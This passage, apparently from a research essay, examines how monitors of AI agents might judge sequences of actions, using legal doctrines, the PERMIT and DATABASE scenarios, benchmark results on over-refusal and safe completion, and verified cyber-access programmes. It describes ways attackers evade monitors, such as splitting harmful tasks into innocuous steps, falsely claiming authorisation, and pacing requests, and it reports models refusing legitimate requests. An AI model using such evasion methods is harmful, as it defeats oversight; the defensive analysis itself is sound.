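The Supreme Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The law at the time punished only "willful" violations, and the majority held that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. It argued that people split cash transactions for reasons that are not obviously wicked. A shopkeeper might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week to lower the risk of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that the bank's reports would attract burglars, or want to hide savings from a former spouse. The majority also cited the Court's 1873 statement that a person could lawfully avoid an 1862 tax of two cents on cheques for $20 or more by paying with two $10 cheques.

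The dissenters replied that anyone convicted of structuring already knows about the reporting rule and intends to evade it. They didn't think that purpose was innocent enough to justify requiring proof of anything more.

The majority expected juries to infer from a defendant's conduct that he knew the law. But according to *Structuring*, a page from the U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual for prosecutors, agents generally had no evidence that the defendant knew structuring was illegal in cases where the investigation had already closed, and prosecutors had to drop many of those cases. In September 1994, eight months after the judgment, Congress removed the "willfully" requirement for this offence, so prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant's purpose was to evade the report.

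A single action can serve a chain of purposes. The shopkeeper splits her cash to avoid a report, avoids the report to avoid an audit, and may want to avoid the audit for any number of reasons. Congress banned splitting cash to avoid the report, a purpose that can be inferred from the deposits, and accepted that the ban would also cover people whose further reasons are harmless. A company writing a list of prohibited purposes also has to choose how far along the chain to go. If it names a more distant purpose, it will stop fewer honest users, but the monitor will find less evidence of that purpose in the action sequence.

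### Bribery and the word "corruptly"

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act is the US law against bribing foreign officials. Its provision for American companies and individuals, in the U.S. Code's *Prohibited foreign trade practices by domestic concerns*, has no threshold like the one for cash. It covers "anything of value", but the act must be done "corruptly" and for a purpose such as influencing an official decision. A gift or fee of any size can therefore break the law, but only if it has such a purpose.

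The provision also covers an offer or a promise to pay. If the firm in PERMIT were American and the official foreign, the firm could commit the offence before paying anything, even if the official later refused the permit. (A prosecutor would still have to connect the sister's fee to the official.) An outcome rule triggered only by payment would therefore apply too late. The list of prohibited end states could include the offer, but offering work to a consultancy is ordinary business unless the firm does it for a corrupt reason.

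### How far a plan must go

An offer can be a crime under bribery law, but that doesn't help a monitor decide what to do when the manager has only asked for a list of officials. The law of attempt covers unfinished crimes. An influential version is in the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute wrote as a model for US state laws. Under its *Criminal Attempt* section, a person commits an attempt by purposely taking "a substantial step in a course of conduct planned to culminate" in the crime.

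The treatise chapter *Model Penal Code* explains that someone who takes a substantial step toward a crime, with the purpose of committing it, is dangerous enough to justify intervention even if the crime is still some way off. But a step counts as substantial only if it strongly corroborates the criminal purpose. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Criminal Attempt*, the official commentary on that state's version of the rule, similarly says the concern is "not with thought or disposition alone" but with conduct that accompanies the purpose.

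This requirement would improve the purpose rule, which depends only on the final probability. Suppose PERMIT takes place in a district where one firm in 25 pays bribes, and the threshold α is 5%. The first request, for a list of officials, is twice as likely to come from a briber as from another firm. It raises the probability of bribery from 4% to nearly 8%, so the monitor blocks it. Most of that 8% comes from the district's bribery rate rather than from anything the manager did.

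A monitor could apply the Code's requirement by setting a minimum for the combined likelihood ratio as well as for the probability. If the conduct had to be at least 20 times as likely from a briber as from an innocent person, requesting a list of officials would never be enough by itself, however corrupt the district. All four requests together have a ratio of 60, so they would meet this minimum. In DATABASE, turning off the backups would corroborate little, because engineers also do this when they retire old systems.

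Older common-law tests for attempt are more flexible. According to *Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts*, another treatise chapter, judges count acts further from the completed crime as attempts when the threatened crime is more serious or the evidence of intent is clearer. The joint formula has much the same effect, because a more serious harm lowers the threshold for blocking and clearer evidence of a harmful purpose raises the estimated risk.

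The Model Penal Code also covers the thief who doesn't know about the auditors' copy. If destroying the records is a crime, he is guilty of attempting it because he believes his action will destroy them. The outcome rule would not stop him, because the auditors would still have their copy.

### Treating linked steps as one

Under the step transaction doctrine in US tax law, judges who decide that several steps are really one transaction can ignore the intermediate steps and tax the whole. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's description of a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only because the detour lowers the tax.

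Courts have used three tests. Vasquez (2008), a lawyer in the Chief Counsel's office of the Internal Revenue Service, applied all three to a group of companies that bought goods at full list price and later received a refund, which lowered the price to the discounted one the group had negotiated with its suppliers. The companies wanted to count the full list price as their cost, which would have reduced their taxable profit.

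Under the end-result test, a court treats the steps as one if the parties intended them from the start as parts of a single plan. Vasquez concluded that they did, because everyone involved knew the true price on the day of each order. Under the interdependence test, the court asks whether the early steps would have been pointless without the later ones. The companies would never have paid the list price without the refund, since they could have negotiated their own discounts. Under the binding-commitment test, there must already be a commitment to the later step when the first one happens, and here the suppliers were legally bound to the lower price. Passing any one test is enough, so the companies could deduct only the discounted price.

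The end-result test is closest to the purpose rule. The binding-commitment test is the easiest to automate, because a program can check whether a payment or a deletion is already scheduled. But nothing commits the manager in PERMIT to paying a fee when he asks for a list of officials, and an attacker has good reason to keep his later steps optional. Courts seldom apply the binding-commitment test, according to The Tax Adviser.

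An attacker who chooses steps with some ordinary benefit will usually pass the interdependence test, although the test looks promising for decomposition because it concerns how the steps fit together. Turning off the backups saves the company money immediately, whether the engineer or the thief does it. The step would therefore make sense by itself in the logs, even though the thief gains nothing from it unless he also deletes the table. Vasquez could use the test because no company would have had a reason to overpay without a refund.

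A monitor also has to decide where a sequence begins. In *Gss Holdings (Liberty) Inc. v. United States* (opinion by Cunningham, 2023), a federal appeals court sent a case back because the lower court had looked for the taxpayer's intent at the wrong time. A company had agreed in 2006 and 2007 how it would cover losses on its investments. In December 2011, one day after a bank's subsidiary took over part of that arrangement, the company sold the bank a note at a loss, and a payment of $24 million to the bank followed. The government wanted to judge intent from 2011, while the taxpayer wanted to judge it from 2006 and 2007. The appeals court held that the lower court must first decide when the series began and then determine what the taxpayer intended at that point. One judge dissented, arguing that the lower court was right to look at the substance of the transactions.

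The starting point matters just as much in PERMIT. If the monitor's record begins with the draft contract, it shows an ordinary agreement with a consultancy, but a record that begins a week earlier also shows how the manager found that consultancy. A developer who limits how much history a monitor can read therefore partly decides which purposes it can detect.

A more recent case concerned a related doctrine, which lets courts disregard transactions that lack economic substance. Murphy (2026), writing for a federal appeals court, considered whether the doctrine applied to "Project Soy", a series of transactions by the telecommunications company Liberty Global. Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit endorses broad application of economic substance doctrine* explains that the majority judged the series as a whole, even if some of its steps were basic business transactions.

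PwC's *US Court of Appeals rules against Liberty Global citing economic substance doctrine* (2026) reports that the company had formally agreed that the first three steps neither meaningfully changed its economic position nor served a substantial purpose other than tax. That concession helped the court, but a monitor will almost never get one. A briber, for example, won't admit that the drainage report was a pretext. The judges also split two to one. In June 2026, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Liberty Global Wants Redo of Its $110 Million Tax Refund Appeal* (2026).

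### What a court has that a monitor lacks

A jury considered Ratzlaf's purpose after he had bought the cheques, using the evidence from a full trial. A monitor has only the action sequence and perhaps a few seconds to judge it, and the person it suspects may still be partway through. It can gain time by delaying a step or asking someone, but it can't take sworn testimony or order a bank to hand over its records.

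Inferring purpose from conduct is also safer in a courtroom because investigators and prosecutors have already dropped most of the innocent cases. In PERMIT, the four requests leave the probability of bribery at only about 6%, because so few of the firms waiting for permits are corrupt. If earlier investigation had produced a group of suspects of whom half were guilty, the same four requests would raise it to 98%. Jurors are not allowed to treat the charge as evidence, but their inferences will still be right more often because of this selection. A developer who applies a court's reasoning to users who haven't been screened this way will stop many honest ones.

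A monitor needs less certainty than a criminal court because it doesn't punish anyone. Courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a monitor can reasonably delay a payment when the risk of harm is only a few per cent. For the same reason, it can ignore the question that divided the judges in *Ratzlaf*. Whether a user knows that splitting a task is forbidden matters for punishing him, but much less for deciding whether to delay a payment.

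The cash rules also suggest using a milder response when a rule doesn't require proof of purpose. Exceeding $10,000 leads only to a report, so it is acceptable for the threshold to cover many honest customers. Prosecutors have to prove a purpose for structuring because it can lead to prison. A monitor could similarly log every fee to an official's relative, but block one only when there is also good evidence of corruption.

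### Assigning harms to rules

The people who write a restriction can find out which kind of harm they mean by judging pairs of sequences with the same actions and physical results but different reasons. Ideally, the pairs would come from real investigations that established the reasons. If the writers condemn both sequences in a pair, the harm is state-defined and the outcome rule applies. If their verdict changes with the reason, the harm is purpose-defined. Neither DECOMPBENCH nor Pramod and colleagues' benchmark contains such pairs.

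Even when a harm is defined by its purpose, using visible facts as a stand-in for purpose might work better than trying to infer the purpose itself. Researchers could test this by running the best available stand-in and the best intent monitor on the same pairs, with both set to the same false-positive rate, and counting how many corrupt sequences each one misses.

A company can also improve the stand-in by creating a new fact to check. If it requires staff to file a disclosure before paying any official's relative, a program can test for payments with no disclosure on file. The honest drainage firm can meet this requirement, while the briber must either reveal the connection or avoid the form. If he avoids it by splitting the fee into smaller invoices or paying through a cousin's company, the company again needs a rule about purpose, but a narrower one against evading the disclosure.

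## Sequences that legitimate users also request

A disclosure form separates the drainage firm from the briber because only the honest firm is willing to fill it in truthfully. Many honest users have no similar evidence to offer. For example, companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester needs an agent to do much of what an intruder would want: map the company's servers, look for known flaws, try to exploit one, and see how much access it gives.

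Suppose 1,100 people ask for these steps. A thousand are testers with permission and 100 are intruders, half of whom would go on to do harm. Under the purpose rule, every step has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability of a prohibited purpose stays at 9%, the share of intruders in the group. The outcome rule gives everyone a 4.5% risk of harm. That is the correct average for the group, but it matches no individual's risk, which is 50% for an intruder and close to zero for a tester.

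Combining the judgements of purpose and outcome doesn't help, because both start from the same steps. A monitor that reads only the sequence must give the same verdict whoever makes the requests, so it can stop either all 1,100 people or none of them. Doing better requires either information from outside the steps or an agent that does something slightly different from what people asked.

In practice, legitimate and malicious sequences rarely stay identical to the end. For example, a security tester stops and writes a report, while an intruder copies the customer database. But that difference may appear only after the intruder has broken in.

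### A million sequences, 100 of them harmful

Even when the steps do differ, the monitor has to find a few malicious users among a great many honest ones. Suppose an AI company's agents complete a million sequences, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor catches 95 of the 100. (The best monitors in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark caught about that share of split tasks with a false-positive rate of up to 10%.)

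| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 99,990 | about 1 in 1,050 |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | about 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | about 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | about 1 in 2 |

If a person takes five minutes to review each flag, the 10% monitor creates about 8,300 hours of work and the 0.1% monitor creates about 91, which is manageable. But if the 0.1% monitor blocked sequences automatically, it would stop more than ten honest users for each malicious one.

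A second, more careful monitor could check the first one's flags. If the first wrongly flags 10% of harmless sequences and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those, the overall false-positive rate falls to 0.1%. The second monitor can correct flags that come from carelessness, but it doesn't help the penetration tester, because it reads the same steps as the first and has no additional information.

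An average rate also doesn't show which users receive the false alarms. Suppose the 1,000 testers and 100 intruders are part of the million, and the monitor flags everyone who requests those steps and nobody else. It catches every intruder with an overall false-positive rate of only 0.1%, but it also stops every honest tester. A company that wants to know how its monitor affects testers has to measure their false-positive rate separately.

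Stopping them all may still be the right decision. By the calculation used earlier for β, a 4.5% risk justifies blocking if a successful intrusion does more than 21 times as much harm as turning a user away. An attack on a hospital easily meets that condition. But the harm of turning testers away includes missing the flaws they would have found, and an intruder with another tool may find those flaws first.

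### Judging the answer instead of the person

One response is to stop trying to sort legitimate users from malicious ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), makes the main argument for doing this with chatbots. Developers had usually trained models to decide whether a request was safe, then either comply fully or refuse outright. The researchers found that this made the responses of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, depend heavily on wording. It answered one request in full but refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding one that asked for exactly the same information.

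Their alternative, safe completion, trains a model to be as helpful as it can without producing an unsafe answer. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the reinforcement-learning stage, automatic graders score each answer for helpfulness *h* and safety *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

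*r* = *h* × *s*.

The reward multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, so an answer that is either useless or severely unsafe gets nothing. Adding the scores would give a perfectly helpful but severely unsafe answer as much reward as a perfectly safe but useless one. If a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and a limited answer scores 0.6 and 1, the limited answer gets twice the reward. Helpfulness can be indirect, so a model can also score well by explaining clearly why it won't help and suggesting something safer.

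OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour used to restrict answers based on whether the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. OpenAI now considers whether the answer would provide "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, for example through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting or disclosure of sensitive data. A user who asks about car thieves' most effective strategies can get a broad overview of well-known methods, but nothing more detailed.

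Intent still counts in one situation, when a user openly states a wish to do harm. The model should then decline to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. Honest people have little reason to announce a crime they aren't planning, so the announcement is strong evidence of intent. A claim of good purpose is weaker evidence because anyone can make it.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each. A reasoning model graded the answers and sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained with safe completion gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and about equally safe answers to the other two classes. Among safe answers, its helpfulness was a little higher for benign and dual-use prompts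 and more than one point higher on a four-point scale for malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score and a refusal with useful alternatives a higher one.

The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful on 620 prompts related to biological risks, where graders rated 14.7% of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

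Human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automatic graders. On prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the controlled safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

This is good evidence that a model can serve people with ambiguous requests without deciding who is honest, but it doesn't show how much the malicious users among them gained. The grader assigned intent from the prompt alone, so "dual-use" in these results describes how a request reads, and nobody knows what its sender did with the answer.

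### From one answer to a series of actions

Safe completion extends only partly to agents. A model can describe car theft in less detail, but some actions, such as making a payment, have no milder version, so the agent has to either act or refuse. Other actions do have one. For example, an agent can rename a table and wait thirty days before deleting it.

The reward also applies to one answer at a time. Six answers can each score 1 for safety and still be harmful together, as in DECOMPBENCH, where guard models approved nearly all the subtasks. A developer could instead score the whole sequence for helpfulness and safety and multiply the two scores. The safety score would then depend on forecasting the end state, which is difficult over many steps. Applying the exception for openly stated intent would also require the full history, since a user might reveal his plan on Monday and ask for something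 innocuous on Thursday.

Meaningful facilitation is an even worse fit, because it measures how much the user gains from the help. The manager in PERMIT could look up the officials himself, and his office has contract templates, so the agent saves him perhaps an hour and hardly makes bribery easier. But the agent would be scheduling the bribe, and a firm can reasonably forbid that even if it makes little difference. Facilitation is a sensible test for information, because the user still has to act on it. When the agent carries out the act itself, the developer also has to decide what the agent may take part in.

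### The same task with three stated purposes

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models adjust their behavior when the user states a purpose. It used 115 sets of prompts, each about a single task. Every set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version, matched for topic, detail and complexity, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version, for a total of 805 prompts. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them and graded the answers of 20 models.

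Models did worst on the dual-use versions. On average, a model answered all five wordings safely in only 53.24% of sets and all five unsafely in 21.39%. In the other 25.37%, whether it answered safely depended on the wording, so a malicious user who gets a safe answer can sometimes get an unsafe one by rephrasing the request.

The researchers also sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave. Outright refusals were very rare.

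| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General answer on the original topic | 22.01% | 58.14% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54.18% | 18.65% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.60% | 52.06% |

Leaving out details is one of the main techniques of safe completion, yet the grader judged 58% of general answers unsafe, a slightly higher rate than for direct answers. Uppaal and colleagues explain that an abstract answer can still reveal how something works and where it is weak. Models may save general answers for the riskiest prompts, which would skew the comparison, but 58% is still a poor result for an approach meant to be cautious. Changing the task worked much better than giving a general answer.

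GPT-5.4 had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness, 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average of 0.42, but it still answered some prompts unsafely. When the researchers showed it such prompts and asked what kind of answer was appropriate, it often recognised that it should have held back. It had more trouble acting on the risk than detecting it, and a separate monitor might help with that.

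The grades are uncertain. On dual-use answers, the automatic harm score differed from the average human score by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while individual annotators' scores differed from the other annotators' average by 0.56. The prompts are also synthetic. Each is a single exchange, so the benchmark doesn't cover risks that build up over a conversation, as Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge.

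A more basic limit on using these results to support judging by purpose is that the benchmark includes only the intent expressed in the prompt. A model that responded perfectly would therefore give the most help to anyone who sent the benign version, including a malicious user who had worked out which version to send. The grader does check the answer to the benign version for harm, which limits what such a user could obtain, but that protection comes from judging the answer rather than the stated purpose.

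### How people want models to answer

In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked 95 people how a model should respond to seven everyday requests. They told respondents that refusing could turn away normal users and answering could help malicious ones.

| Request | Lean towards answering | Unsure | Lean towards refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
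| How scammers obtain personal information, to prevent it | 56.9% | 28.4% | 14.7% |
| Common scams, to check whether parents have fallen for one | 53.7% | 32.6% | 13.7% |
| Gaslighting tactics, to recognise manipulation | 49.5% | 37.9% | 12.6% |
| How a burglar in the news did it, out of curiosity | 47.4% | 29.5% | 23.1% |
| How hackers broke into a website in the news | 23.2% | 42.1% | 34.7% |
| How someone made a bomb in a school laboratory | 12.6% | 21.1% | 66.3% |
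| Names of pornographic sites, to block them for a child | 9.5% | 17.9% | 72.6% |

The responses seem to fit a rule based on what the answer contains better than one based on the user's stated reason. Most respondents leaned towards refusing a parent who had a good reason, blocking pornographic sites, while few leaned towards refusing someone who was merely curious about a burglary. This evidence is only suggestive, because the seven requests differ in several ways at once, and with 95 respondents each percentage could be wrong by about ten points even if the sample were random.

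In a separate question, 66.3% of respondents reported that a model had refused a request they considered legitimate. This suggests that many people, not just a few specialists, have experienced mistaken refusals. It doesn't give a false-positive rate, because people may remember one refusal among thousands of answers, and some of the refusals may have been justified.

### Purposes that cost nothing to claim

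Xu and colleagues point out that identical wording can't reveal a difference in hidden intent. Asking users to explain themselves wouldn't solve this, because an intruder can claim to have permission as easily as a tester can. Their answers would be no more informative than the manager's would be in PERMIT.

In the espionage campaign of September 2025, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 successfully posed as security professionals. The false claim was easy to make, and an honest tester would have said exactly the same thing.

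Anthropic says it detected the group because the attack was sustained. At its peak, the campaign involved thousands of requests, at rates of several operations per second. This gives some support to judging sequences by purpose, because a long record revealed the purpose that the separate tasks had concealed. But a handful of intrusions succeeded before Anthropic detected the group, and it doesn't specify which features of the activity triggered the detection. A large authorised test can also be fast and persistent. The group could presumably have worked more slowly, though it would have lost much of the advantage of using an agent.

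Evidence is more useful to a monitor when an impostor would struggle to produce it. Suppose all 1,100 users must supply an authorisation that the owner of the target systems confirms. Of the 1,000 testers, 800 can supply one, and 2 of the 100 intruders fake one. Intruders then make up only 1 in 401 of the 802 users who pass, but about a third of the 298 who fail. The other 200 who fail are honest testers whose client was slow to reply or who have no formal client.

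Authorisation from a system's owner matters whether a sequence is judged by inferred purpose or by predicted outcome. It is evidence about purpose, and it also changes which outcomes are prohibited, since breaking into a system is allowed when its owner has hired someone to do it.

### Verified access in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both run this kind of check for cybersecurity work, but they mostly check the user's identity and employer instead of each target. OpenAI began letting individuals verify their identity in February 2026, and two months later expanded the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the risk depends on the user, signs that the user is trustworthy and the level of access, as well as on the model. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses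 less security work.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still bans verified users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems destructively or without permission. To enforce that ban, OpenAI has to keep monitoring what they do.

TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that by August, OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, had two tiers called Blue and Red. In November, OpenAI offered a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, first to a limited number of Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, its safeguards include stricter identity and account checks, more monitoring, and a model that checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.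 So OpenAI uses identity to decide who may use the model, and continues to judge the sequence of actions afterwards.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives dual use as the reason its generally available models "block most cyber work". The programme, which Anthropic reorganised in October, gives approved users fewer blocks, in three tiers. Defense Access covers investigating incidents, analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds penetration tests and simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test. Specialized Access is for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank networks, and Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government.

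To show the effect of the tiers, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations, five times each under each set of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results.

| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No verified access | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
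| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

Without verified access, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. With Red Team Access, the model did about as well as with no safeguards, a 67.6% success rate, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The tasks were the same, so the difference in results came almost entirely from the user's status.

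This is a reasonable answer to sequences that look identical, but it relies mostly on the application process to screen out attackers. Someone who stole or bought a Red Team account would face no real-time block on these tasks. Anthropic still blocks actions like deploying ransomware in real time, and it requires participants to let it retain data so it can look for misuse. The experiment doesn't measure how well that works or how often the safeguards at each tier interrupt honest work.

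Verifying a user's identity also doesn't establish their purpose. The thief in DATABASE is an employee with a legitimate reason to have access to the database, and the manager in PERMIT works for the building firm. Both would pass any identity check. These checks help most against outsiders who pretend to be professionals. They mainly serve to deter insiders, because the company knows whom to question afterwards.

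### Who is left out

Established institutions are the easiest applicants to verify. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland among those with access. Individuals have a harder time getting access. Anthropic accepts independent researchers for Defense Access if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities, which beginners lack. Help Net Security notes that individuals currently can't get Red Team Access.

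Some users are hard to admit because of how they work. A consultant may have promised clients that no outside company will store their data, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both want to see how people use their most permissive models. OpenAI warns of limits for customers whose data it doesn't retain and for those who reach its models through other companies' platforms, where it may not see who is asking or why. Anthropic makes an exception for some organisations already approved to use its strongest models without data retention. It also plans to let eligible companies keep the data on infrastructure they control.

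Admission to a lower tier may not be enough either. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) makes the related point that large vendors get time to fix their products, but they depend on free software maintained by volunteers without a corporate security budget. The worry is plausible, though his short post on a personal blog offers no data.

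Both developers have tried to reach some of these people in other ways. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Anthropic (2026) has launched a free service that regularly scans open-source projects with its strongest models, so maintainers learn about flaws without having to qualify for access to those models.

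Neither programme helps people outside cybersecurity. The compliance officer who asks for a list of officials' relatives isn't in any scheme that could confirm she is a legitimate user, and it's hard to imagine one that covers every job in which honest work can look suspicious.

### Partial help

The free scans are also an example of partial help, because they give honest users most of what they need and malicious users much less. Whether partial help beats refusal depends on that difference. If a response is worth *V* to an honest user and does harm *L* when the user is malicious, its expected benefit is

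(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*,

where *p* is the probability that the user is malicious. The table uses invented values and two probabilities from the example above: 1 in 11 for an unverified user and 1 in 401 for one with a confirmed authorisation.

| Response | *V* | *L* | Benefit, unverified | Benefit, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | 100 | 5,000 | −364 | +87 |
| Partial help that changes the task | 60 | 300 | +27 | +59 |
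| Partial help that still reveals the method | 60 | 1,200 | −55 | +57 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these values, an unverified user should get the changed task and a verified user should get full help. Refusing an unverified user is better than giving partial help that still reveals the method, a danger Uppaal and colleagues found in general answers.

When an agent changes the task, it usually adds something an honest user won't mind, such as a copy of the DATABASE table in an archive the user can't erase. An agent that finds a security flaw can report it to the software's maintainers with a proposed fix, which suits someone who wants the flaw repaired.

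A milder version of the task doesn't suit a penetration tester, who may have to show that a flaw really gives access before the client will pay to fix it. When honest users need the dangerous part of a task, a milder version is no use to them, so the developer has to rely on verification or accept that the agent will turn some of them away.

### What would settle the dispute

AI companies have the records to test the central factual question, which is whether the steps alone can distinguish honest from malicious users. They could take sequences from verified testers and from accounts banned for confirmed attacks, remove the names and stated purposes, and see whether a monitor can tell the two groups apart. If its AUC were close to 0.5, inferring purpose from the steps would be pointless for this kind of work, and companies should put their effort into verification and safer versions of the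 task. If the AUC were high, companies would have a case for letting unverified users do more and stopping them only when their behaviour began to diverge from that of legitimate users.

The comparison would be somewhat biased towards purpose inference, because the banned accounts belong to attackers whom a monitor or investigator has already caught. Researchers could reduce this bias by adding sequences from professional testers hired to imitate both honest clients and careful attackers.

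The test would also need to be large. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms on 30,000 harmless sequences, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.01% at the 95% confidence level. In the example of a million sequences, only about half its flags would be right at that rate. Most of the harmless sequences should come from people who do dual-use work, because ordinary office tasks would understate the false-alarm rate for those people.

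Researchers still need to measure how much partial help aids someone who means harm. So far, they have mostly relied on automatic graders, which estimate this by reading the answers. A more direct method would be to give skilled testers full help, partial help or none, have them attack test systems built for the purpose, and record how far each group gets. If the group with partial help got no further than the group with none, a developer could offer partial help to everyone without asking who they were.

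## Harmful combinations that nobody has listed

The purpose rule relies on a written list of goals and the outcome rule on a written list of end states, so companies can't use either to prepare for a harm nobody has thought of. By contrast, they can verify penetration testers because they already know that testers and intruders ask for the same steps.

Nobody could complete either list. The 335 office capabilities in Kothamasu and colleagues' experiment form 55,945 pairs and about 6.2 million sets of three, without counting different orders. Most are harmless, but no team could check them all.

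### A missing goal, a missing end state and a wrong forecast

Suppose the manager in PERMIT wants to get the official off the case instead of bribing them, because the official is strict about flood risk and the deputy is more lenient. The manager hires the sister's consultancy and immediately discloses the contract to the permit office, so the official has to withdraw and the deputy decides. The manager makes the same four requests as before, then asks the agent to send the disclosure.

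The monitor's list of purposes contains only ordinary business and bribery. In the earlier calculation, the four requests were 60 times as likely from a briber as from another firm. If half of ordinary firms would send the disclosure but only one briber in 100 would, all five steps together are only 1.2 times as likely from a briber as from an ordinary firm. Now suppose that one firm in 1,000 wants to remove an official, is just as likely as a briber to make the four requests, and always sends the disclosure. The five steps are 120 times as likely from that firm as from an ordinary one.

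| Goal | Firms per 1,000 | Likelihood ratio | Probability, two goals listed | Probability, all three listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | 998 | 1 | 99.88% | 89.2% |
| Bribery | 1 | 1.2 | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| Removing the official | 1 | 120 | not considered | 10.7% |

The disclosure that cleared the honest drainage firm causes the harm here. With a threshold of 5%, the monitor would block it if the third goal were on its list. If that goal is missing, nearly all of its probability goes to ordinary business, and the monitor assigns about the same probability to the manager's innocence as it did before his first request.

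A developer could add a goal called "something else", but the monitor would need to know how likely the five steps are under it. If that goal covers every possible sequence, each one gets only a tiny probability. The monitor would then choose "something else" only when every listed goal explains the steps badly, and ordinary business explains these five fairly well.

The outcome rule does no better, even with a perfect forecast. The monitor correctly predicts that the official will withdraw, the deputy will grant the permit and the consultancy will deliver its report. None of those results is on the prohibited list, so the monitor assigns zero probability to a prohibited end state. A rule against undisclosed payments to officials' relatives wouldn't help either, because the disclosure is on file.

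A monitor can also make the wrong forecast when the right end state is on its list. In DATABASE, suppose the honest engineer copies the refund table to an archive, and the monitor detects the copy and allows the deletion. That night, an automatic job removes any archived copy whose original no longer exists. The monitor could predict what the deletion and the job would each do, but it had never encountered the two together. This problem differs from the loss of accuracy over long forecasts, since the harm comes one step after the deletion.

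Sometimes one list covers a gap in the other. If "the only copy of a financial record is gone" is a prohibited end state, a monitor can stop the deletion even when the user's reason isn't on the list of goals. But when neither the goal nor the end state is listed, as in the case of the strict official, combining the rules doesn't help, because the joint formula gives nearly all the probability to ordinary business, for which the predicted harm is almost zero.

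### Recognising a goal outside the list

Researchers on goal recognition usually assume that the list of candidate goals includes the true one. The standard definition, as *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) sets it out, requires this and also requires the answer to name at least one candidate. The paper's example is someone stacking lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. If that person were spelling LED instead, they would first put the E on the D, and the program would have to answer RED or BED.

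*GRAIL* (2026), which learns how agents behave when pursuing each candidate goal, also assumes a closed list of goals. According to the paper, handling unknown goals requires additional tools, such as novelty detection or goal discovery.

A language model can guess at a user's goal even if nobody has listed that goal for it. One prompt from the work on decomposition attacks already has the monitor write its own hypotheses about the user. With that prompt, a monitor might guess that the manager wants the official off the case. No rule would cover that goal, so the monitor would have to decide for itself whether the goal is acceptable.

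### Tests with missing rules and categories

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, tested 13 general language models and seven specialised guards on more than 1,000 agent runs. They altered successful runs to introduce one of 12 kinds of risk, such as a planted instruction, a leaked access key or a tool whose description contradicts its name. The models had to call each run safe or unsafe, in one version of the test without descriptions of the risks and in another with them.

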